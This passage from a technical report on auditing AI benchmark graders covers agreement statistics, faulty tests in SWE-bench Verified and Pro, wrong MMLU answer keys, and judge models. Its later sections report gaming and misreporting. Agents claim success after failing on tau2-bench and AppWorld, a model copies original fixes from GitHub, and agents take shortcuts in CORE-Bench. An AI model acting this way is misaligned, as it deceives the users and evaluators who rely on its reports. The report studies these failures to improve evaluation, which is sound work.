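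NAAIMES advises evaluators to read failed and anomalous runs in particular, to find bugs in an evaluation. To get an error rate as well, the evaluator can make the suspicious cases a separate stratum. Suppose that 50 of the 600 passes in the worked example look suspicious, and reviewers read all of them and find 30 wrong. They also read 100 of the other 550, chosen at random, and find 11 wrong. The estimated number of false passes among all 600 is 30 + 0.11 × 550, or about 90.

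### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many papers summarize an audit by raw agreement, the share of attempts on which the grader and the reviewer gave the same label. Raw agreement can be high even when the grader misses many failures. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, the grader and the reviewer both pass 85 and both fail 5. The grader alone passes another 5, and the reviewer alone passes the remaining 5. They agree on 90% of attempts. But if the reviewer's labels are the reference, the grader caught only 5 of the 10 failed attempts, so its specificity is 50%. A grader that passed everything would also have agreed with the reviewer on 90%.

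Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same pass rate but assigned labels independently of the other. Both raters in the example pass 90% of attempts. By chance they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

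Kappa reveals the weakness in this example, but it also depends on the proportion of attempts that succeeded. The next table shows results for the same grader, with a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 50%, on three sets of attempts.

| True success rate | Raw agreement | Kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 94% | 0.13 | 0.44 |

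From the second row to the third, raw agreement rises and kappa falls by more than two thirds, even though the grader is the same. Youden's J doesn't change because it depends only on sensitivity, the share of true successes that the grader passes, and specificity, the share of true failures that it fails. Adding more successes to the set changes neither share.

None of these measures shows whether a grader's errors are mostly false passes or false fails. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), people checked all 1,800 automatic verdicts on a visual search benchmark and agreed with more than 95% of them in every run. Of the 64 disagreements, 61 were false passes and 3 were false fails, so the automatic score was 3.2 points too high. An evaluator should therefore publish the four counts along with any summary figure.

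### Choosing a judge by Youden's J

When several judge models are available, an evaluator can have each one grade the same labeled attempts and pick the best. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* for picking the judge with the highest J, at least when the purpose is to compare models. Their reason is that the measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by J, as described earlier. Raw accuracy has no such link to the gap. It also depends on the mix of successes and failures in the labeled set, which rarely matches the mix in the evaluation.

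In one example, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the acceptable responses. Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, mainly because nearly all the responses were acceptable. But J, the share of violations caught minus the share of acceptable responses wrongly flagged, is 0.61 for judge A and 0.49 for judge B. If two models truly differed by 10 points in how often they broke the rule, the measured difference would be about 6 points with judge A and about 5 with judge B.

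Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and always ranks judges in the same order as J, yielded the one that best ranked the models 75% of the time. Choosing by accuracy did so 68% of the time, and choosing by F1 62%. The simulated judges had error rates drawn evenly from zero to one, so many were worse than guessing. Real candidates are closer in quality, so the advantage of balanced accuracy could be smaller or larger in practice.

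J weights both kinds of error equally, which doesn't suit every purpose. Only 32% of the responses that judge A flagged were real violations, compared with 41% for judge B, so a team that had to investigate every flag might prefer B. An evaluator who plans to use passed work without further checks cares most about false passes.

J can vary with the kind of attempt being graded, although it doesn't depend on the share of successes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the judge model Mistral Large graded two models' answers to the same biology questions. J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, a difference well beyond chance. On mathematics questions the two values were 0.52 and 0.40, and chance could explain the difference. An audit that covers one model is therefore weak evidence about the grader's J on another.

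### The October 2026 audit of web-agent graders

*Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) audited two graders on MiniWeb, a benchmark that tests agents on 65 imitation websites with tasks such as finding a café on a map or booking a flight. One grader is a set of coded checks on the requests each site received. The other is a judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which reads those requests along with screenshots and a rubric. The two graders agreed on the outcome of 93.1% of 3,689 attempts, with a kappa of 0.85.

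Two graders can agree and both be wrong, so the researchers also had a person label 120 episodes without seeing either grader's verdict. These came from 3,759 episodes that the same ten agents had produced on an earlier version of the tasks. The researchers took half of the sample from the few episodes on which the graders disagreed.

| Passed by | Episodes | Audited | Passed by the human | Episodes each label stands for |
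|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders | 1,235 | 30 | 30 | 41 |
| Neither grader | 2,256 | 30 | 3 | 75 |
| Judge model only | 187 | 36 | 34 | 5 |
| Coded checks only | 81 | 24 | 19 | 3 |

When only one grader passed an episode, the human usually agreed with the pass. This happened in 34 of the 36 reviewed episodes that only the judge model passed and 19 of the 24 that only the coded checks passed. In these disagreements, each grader tended to fail successful work that the other passed. But the two groups contain only 268 episodes, or 7% of the total, and these figures don't measure the graders' errors on the other 93%.

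If all 120 labels counted equally, the estimated accuracy would be 82% for the judge model and 65% for the checks. Both figures are too low because the sample contains many disputed episodes. After weighting, the researchers report 92.2% for the judge model (95% interval 84.5% to 98.1%) and 88.9% for the checks (81.0% to 94.8%).

The audit is good evidence that the judge model was the more accurate of the two graders on these episodes, even though the intervals overlap. Most of the uncertainty comes from episodes that both graders marked as failures. The graders are either both right or both wrong on each of those, so those episodes can't affect which is more accurate. The difference of about 3 points comes entirely from the episodes where they disagreed, which the researchers sampled heavily.

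The audit gives a much less precise estimate of how well the agents did. The human passed 3 of the 30 sampled episodes that both graders had failed. Scaled up to all such episodes, that is about 226 missed successes, nearly as many as the total number of disputed episodes. Including them, the weighted labels give an estimated true success rate of about 45%, while the judge model passed 38% of episodes and the checks passed 35%. The judge model was right on 92% of outcomes but caught only about 83% of the successes. But these estimates depend on just three episodes from a sample of 30, so the number of missed successes could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 580.

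Finding no errors among the episodes that both graders passed is also weaker evidence of the graders' accuracy than it seems. If 5% of those passes were wrong, a sample of 30 would still contain no errors about one time in five.

The published counts are slightly inconsistent. For the 24 episodes that only the checks passed, the paper lists the checks as right on 19 and the judge model as right on 7. These add up to 26, but they should add up to 24 because exactly one of the two graders must be right on each episode. Changing either count to fit the other moves the weighted accuracies by only about 0.2 points.

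The reviewer also found eight tasks with a wrong or unnecessary check, including one that let an agent join a meeting without the passcode. Pham-Dinh and colleagues corrected these, and a final review led to more corrections and the removal of seven tasks. The audited graders were therefore slightly worse than the ones that produced the paper's final scores. The audit also covered only agents that the researchers had not trained, so the graders' error rates remain unmeasured for the trained agents, whose improvement is the paper's main result.

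## Checking tests and answer keys

A test suite or answer key applies the same fixed rule to every attempt at a task, so reviewers can look for its mistakes task by task, sometimes before any model has run. Most published audits cover coding benchmarks, and they found many faulty tasks in two benchmarks that AI companies had used to report progress.

### Which faults cause which errors

The tests in SWE-bench and its successors come from the pull requests that originally fixed the issues. Developers wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix, not to identify every fix that works.

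Some tests are too strict. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the web framework Django crashes when a user submits a date with a very large year, and the issue asks only that the crash stop. The test requires the repaired function to return exactly the text "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that a developer could reasonably return the submitted values instead, as Django already does for other invalid dates. That fix would stop the crash but fail the test. An underspecified prompt causes the same kind of false fail, because it omits something that the tests check and an agent could not reasonably infer.

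Tests that cover too few cases cause false passes. A task from the plotting library seaborn asks for a curve-fitting function that handles missing data in its two inputs. The original test removed data from both inputs at once. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found an agent's patch that passed this test but reported an error when only one input had missing data.

A mistake in the answer key causes both kinds of error. A model that answers correctly fails, and one that makes the same mistake passes.

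### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks (27.6% of the 500) that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

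The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 26 they checked for behavior that the description never mentioned. The other seven had miscellaneous problems. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when drawing diagrams. Its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description did not mention, so a working solution that used a different name failed immediately. Another task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a mathematics function, and its tests checked all three although the description covered only one.

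The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that were hard for o3, and the auditors did not examine the other 362. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, so a model at 80.9% could have gained at most 2.7 percentage points.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been nearly impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI concluded that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. To check this more widely, it had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for certain tasks.

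These two problems led OpenAI to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommend SWE-Bench Pro instead. The problems also make each other worse, because when tests accept only the original fix, a model that remembers that fix has an advantage over one that solves the problem in its own way.

Aggarwal and Hu later searched all 500 tasks for overly strict tests. They gave two judge models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both answers were no. On 206 tasks whose status was already known, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those with sound tests. On the full benchmark, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%.

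Because the judges had only read the tests, Aggarwal and Hu also ran them. They had Opus 5.5 loosen the suspicious requirements and regraded 2,186 failed patches from the leaderboard's top 30 submissions, of which 1,331 (61%) now passed. Loosening any test allows more patches to pass, so they also required the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 120 of 417 patches (29%) passed, 96 of them on five tasks. In four of those five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

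The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of patches that should have passed. Counting all of them as passes would add 33 to 60 tasks to each submission's total, or up to 12 percentage points. METR's maintainer review found a wrongly failed patch on only one of 27 issues, but reviewers who also judge style will accept fewer failed patches.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks. They require longer changes and come with more detailed instructions than those in SWE-bench Verified. The top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation to use the benchmark.

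An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then ran two parallel reviews of those tasks. In one review, AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each task, ran tests and looked for common failures. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

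The engineers and the agents overlapped on 74% of the fault categories that the agents had assigned. This figure measures agreement on what was wrong with a task, not on whether the task was broken. The largest difference was over low-coverage tests, which the engineers judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI also says that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. This is hard to reconcile with 249 broken tasks out of 286, unless "flagged" means the 200 that the agents judged broken or the count of 249 leaves out milder faults.

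### How well the 30% estimate holds up

A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 of the 731 tasks and fails 144. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, it must have passed the rest of the broken ones.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Tasks the model failed | 144 | 144 |
| Broken tasks it passed, at least | 56 | 105 |

Any failure on a sound task would raise these minimums. So "broken" cannot mean "impossible to pass", and a model could pass a broken task in several ways.

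Low-coverage tests are the simplest explanation, since they are too easy to pass. The percentages above correspond to about 30 tasks in the agents' count and 69 in the engineers'. Excluding them leaves at least 26 or 36 passes, respectively, on tasks with other faults.

Some solutions still pass a strict test, because an agent may happen to choose the expected wording or infer it from nearby code. On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. A similar rate on SWE-Bench Pro would more than account for the remaining passes.

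Models may also have remembered or looked up the original fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. A later section covers deliberate exploitation of this kind. Some tasks may also not have been broken. When Dan and colleagues had engineers check 200 tasks flagged in their own audits, the engineers rejected the flag on 45.

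These explanations all concern tasks that OpenAI reviewed in depth. OpenAI counted the other 445 tasks as sound, so any faults among them could only raise the estimate. If 5% were faulty, the total would rise by 22 tasks, or 3 percentage points. The filter probably missed low-coverage tests more often than any other fault, because it relied partly on failed attempts, and a test that accepts every solution produces none.

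Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, reviewed all 731 tasks in October 2026. They counted different things than OpenAI did, so their total is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, although it looks much worse.

| Review | Tasks | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and researcher | 200 (27%) | Tasks judged broken |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 (34%) | Tasks judged broken |
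| Aggarwal and Hu | 258 (35%) | Tests that reject some reasonable correct fix |
| Dan and colleagues | 480 (66%) | Tasks repaired or removed for any reason |

About half of the 480 tasks had problems with the grading software or the computing environment. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests. Such a change doesn't mean earlier verdicts on the task were wrong. Faults that match OpenAI's categories account for 190 tasks (26%): 141 with unstated requirements, 34 with insufficient tests and 15 with instructions that contradict the tests.

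So roughly 30% is a fair estimate of the share of tasks whose instructions and tests didn't match. It is not the share of verdicts that were wrong for any given model, and subtracting it from 100% does not give the maximum possible score.

The repairs are some of the best evidence that agents had failed because of unstated requirements, not difficulty. In one task, an agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions said to fall back on the folder name, which gave "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". Once the instructions said to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems tested solved the task, which none had solved before. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had gone unsolved by every original setup, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. On the 642 tasks that remain, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%.

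### Wrong patches that passed

Three studies looked for the opposite error, wrongly accepted patches, by running extra tests on patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Each study searched more aggressively than the one before.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 passing patches from three coding tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's existing test files, 7.8% of the patches failed. Removing those patches lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 points on average.

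They then had a language model write tests that either the agent's patch or the original fix would pass, but not both. These tests exposed a difference in behavior for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51, often because the issue didn't say what should happen. Counting only the certain errors, they estimated that 11% of passing patches were wrong and that scores were about 6 points too high. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. More testing would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes mostly from vague issues.

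UTBoost, from the same year, used GPT-4o to write additional tests. Where an agent's patch and the original fix gave different results, two of the researchers decided whether the existing tests were inadequate. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks were wrong. The program that reads test results from the log also sometimes read a line of description as the name of a test, so it searched for the wrong names and missed real failures. Correcting this exposed 79 wrong patches.

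In total, Yu, Zhu and colleagues overturned 169 passes on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 tasks. The corrections changed the positions of 11 of 45 entries on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of 44 on the Lite leaderboard. On SWE-bench Verified, Amazon's agent had led the runner-up by 55.0% to 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and the runner-up lost three, which left both at 53.6%.

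In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to alter the original fix so that it still passed the tests but contained a subtle fault, then generated tests to catch that fault. They strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks and applied them to 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth, and all 30 agents changed rank.

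Some of these rejections may themselves be false fails. In one example, the issue was a request to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The original fix converted the password to text, but 25 agents' patches did not, so they fail a new test that supplies a password that isn't text. The patches do behave differently from the original fix, but the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords. A reviewer using Aggarwal and Hu's question might therefore call the new test too strict. *SWE-ABS* does include steps to loosen tests that depend on details of the original fix, but it uses language models to determine which details matter.

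The average score fell by 14.6 points under the stronger tests, while loosening the strict tests would add a median of 9 points for Aggarwal and Hu's top 30. These corrections partly cancel, but an evaluator can't add them because the studies covered different sets of submissions and each may have overcounted the errors it was designed to find. Rankings changed in both studies, so small differences between leading agents depended on which imperfect tests the benchmark used.

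### Correct work that fixed checks rejected

In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent must rerun the code behind a scientific paper and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark team's standard agent program and 78% with Anthropic's own, Claude Code, under the same grading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that correcting grading errors in December 2025 then raised the Claude Code score to 95%.

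After the researcher Nicholas Carlini noticed the errors, the benchmark's developers checked the agent's answers by hand and changed eight fails to passes. Some of those answers had failed because of how the grader allowed for rounding. The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the next result. With three runs, the usual formula puts the limits about five standard deviations on either side of the mean, so if all three runs gave the same number, the grader accepted only that number. Other tasks had ambiguous questions, and the agent had chosen a valid interpretation that the developers hadn't expected.

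They also removed one task because its data was no longer online. The published scores and counts are consistent only if the agent had originally passed this task. It would have passed 35 of 45 tasks at first, and 34 + 8 = 42 of 44 (95.5%) after the changes. Since nobody could reproduce the removed task any longer, the agent's pass on it may have been false.

Later work found many more opportunities for false passes. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined logs of both passed and failed attempts. They found 15 tasks with errors such as wrong answers or faulty grading, and 20 in which an agent could take a shortcut, for instance by reading a result already stored in the files. The December regrading couldn't have found most of these shortcuts because it concentrated on failures.

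It also made comparisons with other models less fair. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a score "with manual validation" only for Opus 4.5, at 95.5%. The next entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62%, has only an automatic score, and some of the answers marked as failures may have been correct too.

Fixed checks on web agents make the same kind of mistake more often. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), six experts labeled 1,302 attempts by four agents on five benchmarks. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes given by the benchmarks' own rules, but the rules passed only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. These rates imply that the rules reported about two thirds as many successes as the experts did (55.9 / 83.8).

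One task was to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, and the check marked it wrong because the answer was not exactly "Acadia National Park". On the WebArena benchmark, such rules lowered some agents' scores more than others'.

| Agent | Success rate by experts | Success rate by rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
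| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than GPT-4o under the rules but lower under the experts' grading. The percentages correspond to about 78 tasks per agent, so the gap was three tasks under the rules and seven under the experts' grading. On this benchmark alone, either order could be due to chance. On VisualWebArena, where tasks involve images, the two agents tied under the rules, but GPT-4o led by 14 points under the experts' grading. The finding that the rules generally underestimate success is much better supported than the ranking, and it matches the direction of the errors in the MiniWeb audit described earlier.

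### Wrong answer keys

Developers have long used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, to test language models. On December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a study of MMLU's answer key, reported in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one.

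The key was wrong on 63 of the 69 questions, and the researchers could not settle the other six. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose an option that matched neither the key nor the models' answer. One typical case was a question about what happens to the US economy when a consumer imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both net exports and GDP fall. The models answered that net exports fall but GDP stays the same, because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

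Agreement among models was a far more reliable sign of a wrong key here than in the cybersecurity study mentioned earlier, which confirmed a wrong key for only 24% of flagged questions. But requiring all 12 models to agree misses many wrong keys. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already corrected 85 keys among the 5,406 questions, and the models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the original keys, so the search missed 51 (60%). If it missed the same share of all wrong keys, the total would be about 63/0.4, or 158, which is 2.9% of the questions instead of 1.2%.

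The search misses a wrong key if even one model dissents, so it will miss many errors on hard or ambiguous questions. As in the cybersecurity study, it also misses errors that the models share with the key, perhaps because they learned the same misconception from textbooks or memorized the key in training. Finding those errors requires an expert to answer a random sample of questions without seeing the key.

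A few wrong answer keys matter more when models score higher. For a model that scores 60%, it hardly matters whether 1% or 3% of the keys are wrong. But if 2.9% were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 97%, and a model that had memorized the wrong keys would score higher.

### An order of checks for a new set of tests

The following order combines the methods above. It starts with checks that take little effort and apply to every task, and leaves the steps that need experts until later, when fewer tasks are still in dispute.

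1. Put the original solution and an unchanged copy of the project through the complete grading software. The first should pass every task and the second should fail every one, as Dan and colleagues confirmed for their revised benchmark. Repeat the runs to find tests that give inconsistent results. Then compare the test names read from the log with the tests themselves, since a faulty reader can spoil good tests.

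2. List everything the tests require. Mark each item as stated in the instructions, settled by the project's existing conventions, or open. Judge models can do a first pass, but measure their error rate on tasks whose status is known.

3. Prove each suspected fault by running code. For an overly strict test, write a correct solution that it rejects. For a weak test, write a wrong solution that it accepts. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applied this rule to 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. The auditing models concluded that the tests rejected valid solutions in 1,091 tasks, and both model families used in the audit confirmed 963 of them.

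4. Run several strong agents and read their attempts. Dan and colleagues found 39 faulty-looking tasks this way that comparing the instructions with the tests had missed. Weak agents won't expose the same faults, because they rarely get far enough to produce a valid alternative. When CORE-Bench's developers wrote its grader, the best agents scored about 20%. Read the passes as well as the failures, to catch shortcuts.

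5. Look for wrong solutions that pass. Run the project's entire test suite, and then generate tests that distinguish the agents' solutions from the original. A person should decide whether each difference is an error. Put any new test through step 2 before adding it, since it may be too strict.

6. Repair or remove the faulty tasks. Dan and colleagues add the missing requirement to the instructions, leave the tests alone, and have an engineer who has never seen the original solve the task from the new text. This can give away the answer, and the SWE-Gym audit accepted only 184 of 588 attempted repairs. Loosening the test avoids that problem but can let wrong solutions through. One of Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would have accepted a path to a program in the wrong folder.

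7. Regrade every system's saved attempts with the corrected tests, and publish the result under a new version number. Then draw an audit sample of passes and fails to measure the errors that remain. Repeat from step 4 when much stronger agents appear.

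## Checking language models used as graders

Unlike a test suite, a judge model makes a new judgment for each attempt, which can depend on how the agent described its own work. Evaluators therefore have to test a judge on attempts that already have reference labels. The judges tested so far had very different evidence to work with. Some hardly beat guessing, while one recognized 70 of 72 correct answers and passed no wrong ones.

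### How a judge model reaches a verdict

The evaluator writes a prompt containing the task, the success criteria and a record of the attempt, usually a transcript of the agent's messages, actions and tool results. Some evaluators add a reference answer, and some let the grading model run code, open files or query a database. The grading model writes out its reasoning and returns a verdict, sometimes with a confidence figure.

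A transcript contains evidence, such as the payment system's reply to a refund request, and claims, such as the agent's message that the refund went through. Only a judge with access to the payment records could check whether the refund was made.

Lù and colleagues found judges misreading agents' accurate accounts and accepting false ones. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart, told the user so and stopped, but the judge, GPT-4o, wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal. In another attempt, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then said it had succeeded. The judge repeated the false claim and passed the attempt.

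### Agents that report success after failing

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents make such claims. The study used 9,876 published attempts at tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, from eight model families (counting Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet separately). The benchmark's check of the final state passed 8,146 attempts and failed 1,730. Advani sorted the failures into three classes by searching each closing message for telltale phrases:

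- In a false success, the agent claims to have completed an action. There were 616 of these (36%).
- In an honest failure, the agent says that it can't do the task, hands over to a person or is still asking for permission. There were 753 (44%).
- The other 361 (21%) were ambiguous, because the message contained both kinds of phrase or neither.

Human labels for 200 failures, 100 from each of the first two classes, matched the phrase search on 91.5% of them. Advani reports a kappa of 0.86, but the kappa calculated from these figures is at most 0.84. GPT-5, given the same definitions, matched the human labels on only 83.5%.

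| Domain | Attempts | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The paper's summary gives the range as 45% to 48% for airline and retail. In those two domains, about 10% of all attempts ended in a false claim of success. A grader that accepted every such claim and made no other errors would report a success rate of 88% instead of 78%.

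In telecom, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see whether the problem is gone, which may discourage false claims. But Advani had only one such domain, with 15 false successes, and doesn't treat the difference as proof of a cause. The classes also depend on the benchmark's own check, so if it wrongly failed an attempt, a true report of success would count as a false one.

False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A judge that relies on closing messages would therefore pass a far larger share of Qwen's failures and distort a comparison between the two models.

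Advani avoided interpreting messages by using AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment and music apps, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed attempts with such a record (75.8%), the agent had recorded "success". This covers only the two agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure, since the other two always recorded success when they finished. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

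### How often judges missed false successes

Advani gave a sample of 295 tau2-bench attempts to five judge models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge returned a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with a confidence rating. The study measured the judges' performance by AUROC, here the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random true success. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

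Sonnet 4.5 had the best AUROC across five prompts per judge, scoring 0.64 with the closing message removed. It scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's full task specification. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, trained on labeled attempts, scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Its AUROC fell to 0.69 or less when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, so each new application would need its own labeled examples.

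When each method flagged the 10% of attempts it rated most suspicious, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. These figures are not directly comparable because false successes were much more common in the judge's test set. The published precision figures imply that they made up about 45% of that set, so flagging 10% of it could have caught at most 22% of them. In the classifier's test set, the share was about 7%. Adjusted to that share, the judge's result is about 16%, only slightly more than the 10% that random flagging would catch. The classifier's 72% is probably too high for new tasks, since it implies an AUROC above 0.9, which Advani found only when training and test attempts could share tasks.

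Advani attributes this to confident language. Among failed attempts, the judges consistently rated honest failures as more suspect than false successes. But the pattern held even when Advani removed all of the agent's own text, so wording can't be the whole explanation.

The study also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54. That test compared false successes with honest failures and included no successful attempts. A perfect judge would mark both groups as failures and score about 0.5, so the result does not show that the judges mistook failure for success.

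### Judges of web tasks and tool use

Lù and colleagues also used their 1,302 expert-labeled web attempts to test 12 judges, which differed in the underlying model and in how they presented the attempt to it. At least 30% of every judge's passes were attempts that the experts considered unsuccessful. The experts agreed most often with the passes of GPT-4o given a text description of the final page. They agreed with 69.8% of its passes, and it passed 83.1% of the attempts they considered successful. It therefore reported about 19% more successes than the experts did, while the benchmarks' fixed rules had reported about a third fewer.

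The excess varied between agents. On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge raised Llama 3.3's score by 5 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 19, which put Qwen ahead of the GPT-4o agent, although the experts had ranked the GPT-4o agent higher. Giving a judge more evidence didn't always improve its precision. A judge based on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% when given a screenshot of the final page and 62.1% when also given the text description.

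These judges date from April 2025, and later ones have done better. The judge in the MiniWeb audit described earlier was given the requests that each website received, and had an estimated accuracy of 92%. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research judge for agents that operate a computer. It examines all the screenshots, uses criteria that don't overlap, and scores the process separately from the outcome. According to the summary *The Universal Verifier for Agent Benchmarks*, the judge's false-positive rate is near zero, while two earlier judges had rates above 45% and 22%.

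*AgentJudgeBench* tested six judges on 3,808 workflows in which some tool calls depend on the results of earlier ones, as when an agent has to look up an order number before it can cancel the order. The judges agreed less with a programmatic reference as the tasks became harder. On hard tasks without a supplied answer, all six judges were between 77% and 82% accurate, whatever their size.

That range is hard to interpret without separate rates of false passes and false fails. The judges' similar results could come from a shared limit, ambiguous cases, or errors in the reference. Which judge did best clearly depended on the reference. With answers supplied, QwQ-32B agreed best with the programmatic reference, while a human validation study found GPT-OSS-120B closest to people.

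Supplying correct answers slowed the decline on harder tasks, but it lowered agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These judges may have held the agent too closely to the supplied answer and rejected valid alternatives. Detailed rubrics raised agreement by up to 6.5 points, though not for every combination of judge and agent. Asking the judge to reason step by step made almost no difference.

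### Bias from wording and model family

A preliminary test by Advani provides the most direct evidence that wording changes results. Rewriting the closing messages of honest failures in the style of a confident success flipped the result in roughly 20% to 25% of cases, for both the judges and the word-counting classifiers. The agent's actions were the same in both versions, so the change came from the message alone.

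Judge models may also favor output from their own family, but the available pass labels don't show a clear effect. On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge overrated the GPT-4o agent by 8 points, compared with 9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 19 for Qwen2.5-VL. On WorkArena++, a set of office software tasks, the same judge underrated the GPT-4o agent by 7 points. These results cover only one judge and a few dozen tasks per agent, so they can't rule out a small preference, and newer models may behave differently.

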